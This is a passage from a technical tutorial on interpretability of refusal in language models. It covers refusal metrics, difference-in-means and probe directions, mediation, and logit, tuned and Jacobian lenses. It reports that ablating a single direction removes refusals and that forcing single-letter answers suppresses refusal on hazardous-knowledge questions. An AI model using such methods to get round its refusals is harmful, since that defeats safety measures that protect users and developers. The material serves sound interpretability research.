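# Logit-lens and causal tests of refusal directions in language models

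## Refusal, candidate directions and what it means to mediate

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, mostly for safety. For example, a model should refuse to help with a burglary but still provide a cake recipe. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks, have tried to find where in that computation a model determines whether it will refuse. Many of them look for a direction in the space of the model's internal activations that separates requests the model will refuse from requests it will answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on this idea, reports that removing one direction stopped refusals in 13 open chat models and that adding it produced them.

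A direction that separates the two groups of requests is usually easy to find. It is harder to tell whether the model uses that direction when it refuses, and the answer depends a good deal on how we score refusals and what we mean by "uses".

### From prompt to token scores

Nearly all current chat models are decoder-only transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, for each token. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector, and each layer then adds to it. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the residual stream holds 2,048 numbers at each position and passes through 28 layers.

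A layer adds twice. Its attention part gathers information from the current position and earlier ones. Its second part, a small feed-forward network called an MLP, works on each position separately. If $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the state at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

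Unrolling these equations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, shows that the state at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have written. This is what makes talk of directions reasonable. One layer can write a vector into the sum and a later layer can read it back with a dot product, even though many other vectors share the same space. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the state that happens before each part reads it.)

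After the last of the $L$ layers, the unembedding turns the final state into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a dot product between the normalised final state and a vector belonging to that token. The softmax function converts the logits $z_t$ to probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. Most experiments on refusal use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time.

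Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position of the prompt is therefore the only one with access to the entire prompt, and its final state produces the first token of the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives another reason for reading activations there: the model has generated nothing yet, so the state cannot contain traces of an answer already under way.

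The last position rarely holds a word the user typed, because chat software wraps each message in a template whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Arditi and colleagues searched all of these closing tokens for a direction, since the best position varies between models. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought between the prompt and the answer, so Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took directions from both the end of the instruction and the end of the thinking.

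### What counts as a refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) worked with four broad groups: refusals for safety or policy reasons, refusals because the model lacks an ability, refusals because the request is too vague to answer, and over-refusals, which are mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Kazei studied another kind, in which a model declines a factual question because it does not know the answer. A direction found with one kind of refusal may not carry over to another, so it matters which kind an experimenter collected.

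How the experimenter recognised a refusal matters just as much. The oldest method is to match stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues compiled a list of strings such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. The method is easy to run and reproduce, and most of the answers it flags are refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) hand-coded 67 answers that a phrase filter had flagged and found that 63 were refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. All 54 answers that opened with the phrase were refusals.

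That audit could only catch false alarms. Missed refusals are the bigger worry, and their number depends on how the model under study words its answers. Yang and colleagues tested phrase matching on a reasoning model's answers to 50 harmful instructions. It wrongly flagged none of the compliant answers but caught only 36% of the hand-labelled refusals, while a guard model, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, caught 84%. The gap between phrase matching and a trained classifier is much smaller on more conventional chat answers. Joad and colleagues had three people label answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier with a specific output for refusal, did so 96.3% of the time.

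WildGuard belongs to the second family of methods, in which a judge model reads the whole answer. The judge can be a purpose-built classifier or a general language model instructed to look for refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists both and warns that ready-made classifiers may miss the way a particular application phrases its refusals. A judge also needs rules for answers that are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it is a vague deflection with no content, or if it stays on topic but leaves out everything the user could act on. It labels a request for clarification as ambiguous. Other researchers and ordinary readers would draw these lines differently. The three annotators in the work of Joad and colleagues disagreed on about 11% of answers, including one in which the model declined to give specific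 pest-control advice and then offered general information about bed bugs.

Some judges score harmfulness instead of refusal. Arditi and colleagues paired their phrase score with a safety score from Llama Guard 2, which classifies whether an answer contains harmful content. An incoherent answer to a harmful request can therefore count as safe without being a refusal. On harmless requests, the safety score can't distinguish refusals from helpful replies, because both are safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a later version of Llama Guard usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did on fine-tuned models.

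Both methods need a complete answer, which gets expensive when an experiment covers every layer and position for hundreds of prompts. The first-token refusal metric avoids generation. It rests on the observation that a given model begins most of its refusals in the same few ways. Arditi and colleagues collected the first tokens of these refusal openers into a set $R$ for each model family. For Google's Gemma the set has a single member, "I", as in "I cannot"; for the Qwen chat models it has two, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The metric adds up the probability of those tokens at the last prompt position and takes the log-odds:

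$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

As a small example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits "I" 3, "As" 1, "Sure" 2 and "Here" 0, and $R$ contains "I" and "As". The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the openers hold 22.80 out of a total of 31.19, which makes $P_{\text{refusal}} = 0.73$. The metric is $\log(22.80/8.39) = 1.0$. If an intervention lowers the logit of "I" from 3 to 0, the openers' share drops to 0.31 and the metric to −0.81. The metric is zero when the openers hold exactly half the probability. The logarithm keeps differences visible at the extremes. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly alike, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

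Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use a similar measure, a margin that compares the refusal openers with a list of compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here" and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The margin and the log-odds are equal in the four-token example, but they can differ in a real model. For instance, if an intervention moves probability to an unrelated token, the log-odds fall, but the margin may not change.

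The first token does not always predict whether the full answer is a refusal. Foo and Lee compared the sign of their margin with labels for the full answers on 180 items. The two agreed on 81% of all items and on 97% of those where the margin exceeded 3 in either direction. Agreement was only 70% among the 60 answers that the model gave after an intervention, because the intervention had left the margins close to zero. The metric is therefore least reliable in the cases that a causal experiment creates. Kazei found a wider gap. Sufficiently strong pushes towards refusal made a small model start 97–100% of its formerly wrong answers with a refusal opener, but a judge counted only 30% of the full answers as refusals. The model would begin "As of 2024" and then state a fact.

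The invented answers below show how the scores can differ. In these examples, the openers are "I" and "As", and the phrase list contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI".

| Answer | First token | Phrase match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with that." | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| "As of 2024, the record holder is…" and a name | refusal | answer | answer |
| "Better to ask a pharmacist about this one." | answer | answer | refusal |
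| A short story in which a character says "I cannot" | answer | refusal | answer |

It is reasonable to scan layers with the first-token metric but base claims about behaviour on a judge that reads full answers, because the first token shows only how an answer begins.

### Two ways to obtain a direction

Suppose now that a researcher has run many prompts through a model, saved the activation at one layer and one position for each, and labelled every prompt as refused or answered. A logistic-regression probe learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

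$$P(\text{refused} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The points where the probe gives even odds form a flat boundary, and $w$ stands at right angles to it. Scaled to unit length, $w$ is the probe direction. In practice researchers standardise the activations first and add a penalty on large weights; *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical recipe of this kind. A probe fitted to standardised activations has its weights in the wrong units for an intervention, so one has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate before using the vector inside the model.

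The difference in means requires no fitting:

$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one class. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every closing template token, which gave them a whole set of candidates to choose from. The length of $r$ is useful too, since it tells how far apart the two averages lie and so gives a natural size for later interventions.

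Neither recipe separates harmfulness from other differences between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also blunt commands and the harmless ones are polite questions, both vectors will reflect bluntness as well. For this reason, Foo and Lee, whose harmless prompts came from templates, call their vector "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness.

Even on identical data the two vectors generally differ. The difference in means depends only on the two class averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, while logistic regression uses every training activation to get the best separation. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, makes the relation exact for an idealised case. With unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, the probe direction is

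$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The two vectors point the same way if the spread is equal in all directions, and otherwise only by luck.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose refused prompts average (1, 0) and answered prompts average (0, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference in means is (1, 0), but the formula gives a probe direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39° away. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it reveals nothing about refusal by itself. But it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting some of it improves the classification. This is a nuisance in an experiment that adds the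 probe direction to a state, because the addition also shifts the second coordinate, where refused and answered prompts do not differ on average.

The probe's direction also depends on the penalty on large weights. As the penalty grows, the probe becomes less able to make such corrections, and in the limit its direction becomes the difference in means (in whatever units the activations have). Two researchers who both report "the probe direction" may therefore have quite different vectors if one regularised more strongly.

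The angle can be large in real models. Kazei measured 63° between the probe direction and the difference in means in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Marks and Tegmark, who studied truth rather than refusal, show that the choice between the two directions can matter causally. They shifted activations along each direction and measured how far the model's output moved between "true" and "false", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions fitted to statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19 for the two kinds of switch, while the difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two directions were about equally accurate as classifiers. With the same training data, the gap mostly closed in the 70B model, so the difference in means does not have a large advantage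 in every model.

### Mediation and four separate claims

In causal analysis, a mediator is a variable that sits on the path between a cause and its effect. Here the cause is the prompt, the effect is the model's refusal or compliance, and the candidate mediator is the state's component along $\hat{r}$ at some layer and position:

prompt → component along the direction → refusal or answer

A component mediates refusal if the prompt changes the component and that change alters the output. The prompt may also affect the output through other paths, so mediation comes in degrees. For example, a harmful prompt might have a refusal metric of 4 and a similar harmless prompt a metric of −4. The experimenter reruns the harmful prompt, changing only the component's value to the one it had in the harmless run. If the metric drops to −2, the component mediates 6 of the 8 points that separate the prompts,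 or 75%.

People who say that a model "has a refusal direction" may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the direction predicts refusal, so the component along it distinguishes refused prompts from answered ones. The second is that changing this component can cause refusal, so pushing along the direction makes the model decline something it would have answered. The third is that refusal needs the direction, so removing the component makes refusals disappear. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity roughly as in the second and third claims. The fourth is that the model's ordinary refusals happen through the direction. This is mediation in the strict sense, and it concerns the component's values when nobody intervenes.

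A direction can be sufficient to cause refusal, necessary for it, or a mediator of it without having the other two properties. Adding a vector can cause refusal without showing anything about how the model ordinarily refuses. For example, adding enough of a vector that closely matches the unembedding of the token "I" late in the network will make almost any model start with "I", whatever the model normally does to decide. Arditi and colleagues excluded the final fifth of the layers from their search to avoid such directions. A component can also be necessary without being a mediator. Later layers might require it to produce a refusal even though it has the same value for harmful and harmless prompts, and so does not carry the difference between them. Finally, a mediator may not be necessary, because later layers can sometimes restore what an experimenter has removed, an effect that researchers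 call self-repair.

For these reasons, some authors are careful with the word "mediate". Joad and colleagues add and remove refusal directions much as Arditi and colleagues did, but say they do so to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish mediation.

High probe accuracy supports only the claim of prediction. The information may be left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use. It may also reflect something that accompanies refusal, such as the prompt's topic or wording, so careful studies compare the probe with a classifier that gets only the prompt's text. Foo and Lee studied a model that takes spoken requests. At every layer they tested in the language model, the component along the difference in means separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing the component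 at layer 8 lowered the refusal margin by 0.10, while removing it at layer 16, where the separation was hardly better, lowered the margin by 7.10.

A direction that predicts a behaviour with statistical significance may still have no causal effect on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies a model's tendency to give way on an answer, but the same caution applies to refusal. One direction predicted capitulation with a score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, and another scored 0.710, but removing either one changed nothing. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, cut reversals by 4.8 percentage points. In this small sample, only the direction with the highest score had an effect when removed, which makes accuracy a sensible guide to what to test next.

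However, a probe can predict accurately and still have no causal effect. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes one, fitted by ordinary least squares, that predicted new data with very little error. Penalised versions predicted less well but did better under intervention. The paper tested probes for continuous quantities, so a logistic probe for refusal may behave differently.

Barez and colleagues caution that even when a direction passes a causal test by steering a model towards or away from refusal, other structures in the network may do the same. Two studies can therefore correctly identify different refusal directions in the same model, even if the angle between them is wide.

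## How the logit lens turns a direction into scores over words

A refusal direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, and you can't tell from the numbers alone how the direction relates to words. The logit lens is the easiest way to find out. It applies the model's last step, which turns the final state into logits, to another vector, either a state from an earlier layer or a direction that a researcher has computed. It uses the model's own weights and needs no training.

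### The computation

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all normalise the final state with RMSNorm. This operation divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a gain vector $g$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2},$$

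where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The unembedding has one row $w_t$ for each token $t$, so the lens score of that token is

$$z_t(x) = w_t \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

The researcher then sorts the vocabulary by score and reads the top of the list, usually about ten tokens.

In this example, we apply the lens to the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a made-up model with two dimensions, four tokens and a gain of (1, 0.5). The direction's root mean square is 0.71, so dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying each component by the gain then gives (0.85, 0.57). Each token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's row in the unembedding matrix.

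| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score | Score without the gain | Score of the reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | (2, 1) | 2.26 | 2.83 | −2.26 |
| "As" | (1, 2) | 1.98 | 3.11 | −1.98 |
| "Here" | (0, −1) | −0.57 | −1.13 | 0.57 |
| "Sure" | (−1, 0) | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.85 |

Without the gain, "As" would rank above "I". Barez and colleagues write the lens as the unembedding times the state, which is a fair shorthand, but computing it that way can give a different ranking.

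The length of the direction doesn't affect the scores. If we double every coordinate, the root mean square doubles too, and dividing by it cancels the change. So when the direction is a difference in means, we can't use the scores to measure how far apart the averages for refused and answered prompts are.

Only differences between tokens' scores matter. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. A direction that gives every token a score of 5 therefore promotes no token over another. This is a reason to compare the scores of refusal words with those of other words instead of reporting them alone.

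Reversing the direction reverses every score, so the bottom of the old list becomes the top of the new one. It is worth reading both ends, and worth checking which class a probe treats as positive. The two ends need not be equally readable. Kazei found that the ten highest-scoring tokens for a probe direction in Qwen3-1.7B were all forms of "as", while the reversed direction gave tokens with no common theme. (Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also adds a fixed vector after the gain. That vector doesn't change sign with the direction, so it is best left out when the input is a direction.)

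### Reading a state and reading a direction

The lens's output means something different for a state than for a direction. Applying the lens to the state at the last prompt position after each layer gives a prediction for each layer. The final state equals the state at layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero, so its output at layer 12 is the prediction the model would make if layers 13 onwards added nothing.

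A direction has no prompt behind it, so there is no prediction to follow. The lens instead lists the tokens that the direction would promote if nothing later changed it. To see why, add a small multiple $\alpha$ of a unit direction $\hat{v}$ to a final state $x$. As long as the addition barely changes the root mean square of the state,

$$z_t(x + \alpha \hat{v}) \approx z_t(x) + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \, w_t \cdot (g \odot \hat{v}).$$

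The last factor is the lens score of $\hat{v}$ up to a positive constant, so the logits of the tokens at the top of the list rise most. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction dominates the state and the logits approach the lens scores.

This derivation holds at the final layer. A direction from layer 12 still has to pass through later layers, which may rotate it, cancel it or use it to add a quite different vector to the residual stream. A list of unrelated tokens may therefore mean only that the direction is not yet in a form the unembedding can decode. Testing whether a clear list predicts the effect of steering requires separate experiments.

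Only some directions yield interpretable tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared steering vectors with the rows of the unembedding and often found that the nearest tokens included some related to the target behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied the lens to vectors from models fine-tuned to behave riskily or safely. Many of the top tokens for the safety vector at layer 22 were words for caution, in English and other languages, but the vectors for the paper's other tasks did not appear interpretable.

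Arditi and colleagues left the last layers out of their search for a refusal direction because they wanted a higher-level feature than the words that open a refusal. A direction chosen this way may well have none of those words at the top of its logit-lens list.

### Refusal words, compliance words and chance

Reading a top-ten list leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. A score fixed in advance is better. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, choose a set $R$ of refusal tokens and a set $C$ of compliance tokens, apply the lens and compute

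$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}.$$

They call this the refusal evidence score. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the score, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. At the final layer, the score is the same kind of margin that Foo and Lee used for the first token of an answer, and the lens extends it to every earlier layer. In the example above, with "I" and "As" in $R$ and the other two tokens in $C$, the direction scores 2.83.

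Zero is not a neutral value for this score. If $R$ has 20 tokens, $C$ has 10 and every token has the same logit, the score is $\log 2 = 0.69$ even though no token is favoured. A few tokens with large unembedding rows can also shift the score.

Every direction, even a random one, has top tokens, so any score or list needs a baseline. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given token's vector is typically about 0.02 in absolute value. But Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 tokens, and the best match among that many independent vectors would have a cosine of about 0.1. Vocabularies also contain many variants of the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Their vectors tend to lie close together, so even a random direction's top tokens can seem to share a theme.

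A sensible check is to put a few hundred random directions through the same lens and see where the candidate's score falls among theirs. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) did something close to this for directions that change which tool a model calls, measuring their cosine with the unembedding rows of the tools' names, scaled by the gain. Over 200 random directions per model, the mean absolute cosine was between 0.011 and 0.015, and the weakest real alignment was 4.3 times the largest of these averages. Because the paper fixed the tokens beforehand, this is much stronger evidence than a list of tokens that looks meaningful after the fact.

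Random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and anything computed from activations reflects that pattern. A harder test is to shuffle the refused and answered labels, recompute the difference in means and apply the lens to the result.

Another test keeps the activations the same and changes the words being scored. Weng and colleagues did this in 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version that had gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to chat and refuse. They measured how much more each attention and MLP update raised the refusal evidence score on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies. In the base models, MLP updates raised the score for the refusal vocabulary only 1.10 times as much as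 for the typical control. After post-training, the ratio was 4.20. The share of this MLP effect that came from the last quarter of the layers also rose, from a median of 23% to 64%.

The same score measures when refusal words appear in reasoning models. In six Qwen models, the MLP contribution stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, then jumped just before the first token of the visible answer. A probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones throughout the reasoning. A low lens score in the middle of a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the prompt as harmful.

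### From the first logit lens to the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Multiplying the intermediate states of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, by the unembedding gave sensible tokens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and layers after those gave better guesses. For example, after "an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was often among the top candidates.

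A network could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the logit lens would then produce meaningless scores. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same unless training pushes them to change. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

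The post also gives an example of what the lens can miss. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks first in the lens only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the information somewhere before that. Similarly, if a refusal token is missing from the lens at layer 10, the model may still have represented a reason to refuse by then.

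*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the logit lens fails on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and a variant that kept the model's last layer in place helped only partly. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

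The lens's readings were systematically biased even where they looked sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions, did the same for the model's real predictions, and measured how far apart the two averages were using the KL divergence. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the real predictions of a small and a very large Pythia model.

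They traced the trouble to two causes. Later layers do not add zero on average, so a lens that leaves them out is missing a constant. And the way the state varies across its coordinates drifts from layer to layer, so the unembedding misreads early states. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x + b_l).$$

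The training objective is to match the model's own output on ordinary text,

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned},\, l}\big) \right],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's real next-token distribution and $p_{\text{tuned},\, l}$ is the lens's. The model's weights stay frozen, and no human labels come in. Starting from the identity matrix, training takes 250 steps. The resulting predictions were closer to the final output than the logit lens's and had much less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

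To use the tuned lens on a direction, one should apply $A_l$ and leave out the constant $b_l$, which is the same with and without the direction and so cancels in the difference between the two states.

A trained lens, like a probe, may rely on information the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks for this. First, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own states. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they saw no direction that mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. Second, they tested whether the lens's and model's outputs change in the same way. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia-160M, replaced the state's components along them with those from another text, and compared the resulting shifts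 in the lens's and model's predictions. The shifts agreed more at deeper layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results make the tuned lens more credible as a summary of what the model is about to predict, but they come from base models on general text and provide no specific evidence about refusal. Barez and colleagues still class both lenses as correlational because neither tests what a decoded token does in the computation.

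### The Jacobian lens and skipped steps

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it may show the output that usually follows from an intermediate state instead of what that state contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt had the answer "red" and required the model to first work out that the planet was Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed Mars and then red, but only in later layers, and it showed meaningless fragments before 58%.

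Their alternative is the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the state at layer $l$ alters the final state at the same position and at later ones, then averages over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\, t'}}{\partial x_{l,\, t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l x)\big).$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

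Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered that concept most reliably on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens, which recovered almost nothing on two of them. On the multi-step tasks, removing the Jacobian lens's directions from the state also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens. But the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst, so the choice of lens depends on whether one wants to predict the output or read what the state currently contains.

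*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives a plausible explanation for why a lens fitted to final outputs differs from one based on derivatives. The fitted lens captures whatever tends to follow from a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing. The review adds that much of the derivative-based lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens, since versions restricted to the next token did only mildly better. It also warns that tokens with larger unembedding rows can crowd top-token lists, which applies to every lens here.

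In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. That constant drops out when the input is a direction, so the two lenses give nearly the same reading of a direction in those layers.

It also affects how we read early states. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. After the first layer, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80% of those early choices. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early choices as the model's own statistical guesses, and report tests of the lens to support this. But a lens whose output came from a constant instead of its input would also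 give common tokens high scores. Refusal openers such as "I" are common words too, so an early rise in their probability is weak evidence of refusal unless it is absent on harmless prompts.

Directions can be quite readable with the better lens, the Jacobian lens. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 334 text concepts in Qwen3.6-27B and summarised the lens's top ten tokens for each. A language model given the summary picked the right concept out of ten candidates 85.3% of the time. The figure was only 61.4% when it worked from the passages that activated the vector most strongly in a search of ten million tokens. The test measures whether a reader can identify the concept in the training texts, and does not show whether Qwen uses the vector.

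### Refusal in open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used the tuned lens to follow refusal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made an open-ended version of each by removing the options. The models refused many of the open-ended questions, but almost never refused when they were given options and told to answer with a single letter.

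At each layer, Epifantsev and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct letter and of a refusal token at the last prompt position. The refusal token was "I" for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen. This token is a good stand-in for refusal on these questions, since 99.5% of refusals in Llama's open-ended answers began with "I", compared with 1.7% of other answers.

With open-ended questions, the refusal token's probability rose gradually, between layers 11 and 25 in Llama and 16 and 35 in Qwen. It rose further for questions that the model usually refused than for those it never refused. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and 22 and 25 in Qwen, while that of the refusal token stayed near zero. These multiple-choice curves looked the same whether or not the model usually refused the open-ended version.

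The gradual rise begins well before the last quarter of the layers, where Weng and colleagues found most of the refusal effect. Part of the difference may come from the choice of lens, since they used the plain logit lens and the tuned lens is designed to detect the eventual output at earlier layers. Any claim that refusal "emerges at layer 11" should name the lens used.

One weakness of the comparison between formats is that Epifantsev and colleagues trained separate lenses on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Nearly all the multiple-choice prompts lead to a letter, so training pushes that lens's probability for "I" towards zero at every depth, almost regardless of what the state contains. Reading both formats through one lens would show how much this matters. The gap between often-refused and never-refused open-ended questions doesn't have this problem, because both curves come from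 the same lens.

Other measurements in the study support the contrast without relying on the trained lenses. At layer 11 of Llama, often-refused questions had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with a difference-in-means refusal direction when they were open-ended, but under 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. With the options kept in the prompt, adding an instruction to answer with only a letter cut the final probability of Llama's refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05, so the instruction suppresses the refusal more than the presence of options does.

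To find the parts of the network responsible, they then used the logit lens to rank Llama's attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, by how much each head's output raised the logits of the four answer letters. The ranking adds up raw logits, so a head that raised every token's logit equally would also score well. Disabling the top ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of the refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers did almost nothing. The effect is small, since most of the probability stayed on the letter. In Qwen, the letter's probability was much harder to lower and the refusal token did not return, so the causal evidence is for Llama only.

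## How a direction's stability across later layers is measured

A direction computed at layer 12 can affect the answer only through the layers after it, which the logit lens skips. Researchers therefore also check whether the direction is still present at layers 13, 14 and beyond. They may test whether refused and answered prompts differ along the same direction at both layers, whether a probe fitted at the earlier layer still works at the later one, or whether a change made at the earlier layer persists at the later one. A direction can do well on one of these tests and fail another completely.

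### Cosine between directions fitted at different layers

The simplest measure is to compute the difference in means separately at layers $l$ and $m$, scale both vectors to unit length and take their dot product:

$$c(l, m) = \hat{r}^{(l)} \cdot \hat{r}^{(m)}.$$

Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a square heatmap with ones along the diagonal. If the direction stabilizes at some depth, the later layers form a block of high values.

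Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the averages add up too, and

$$r^{(m)} = r^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l}^{m-1} \Delta_j,$$

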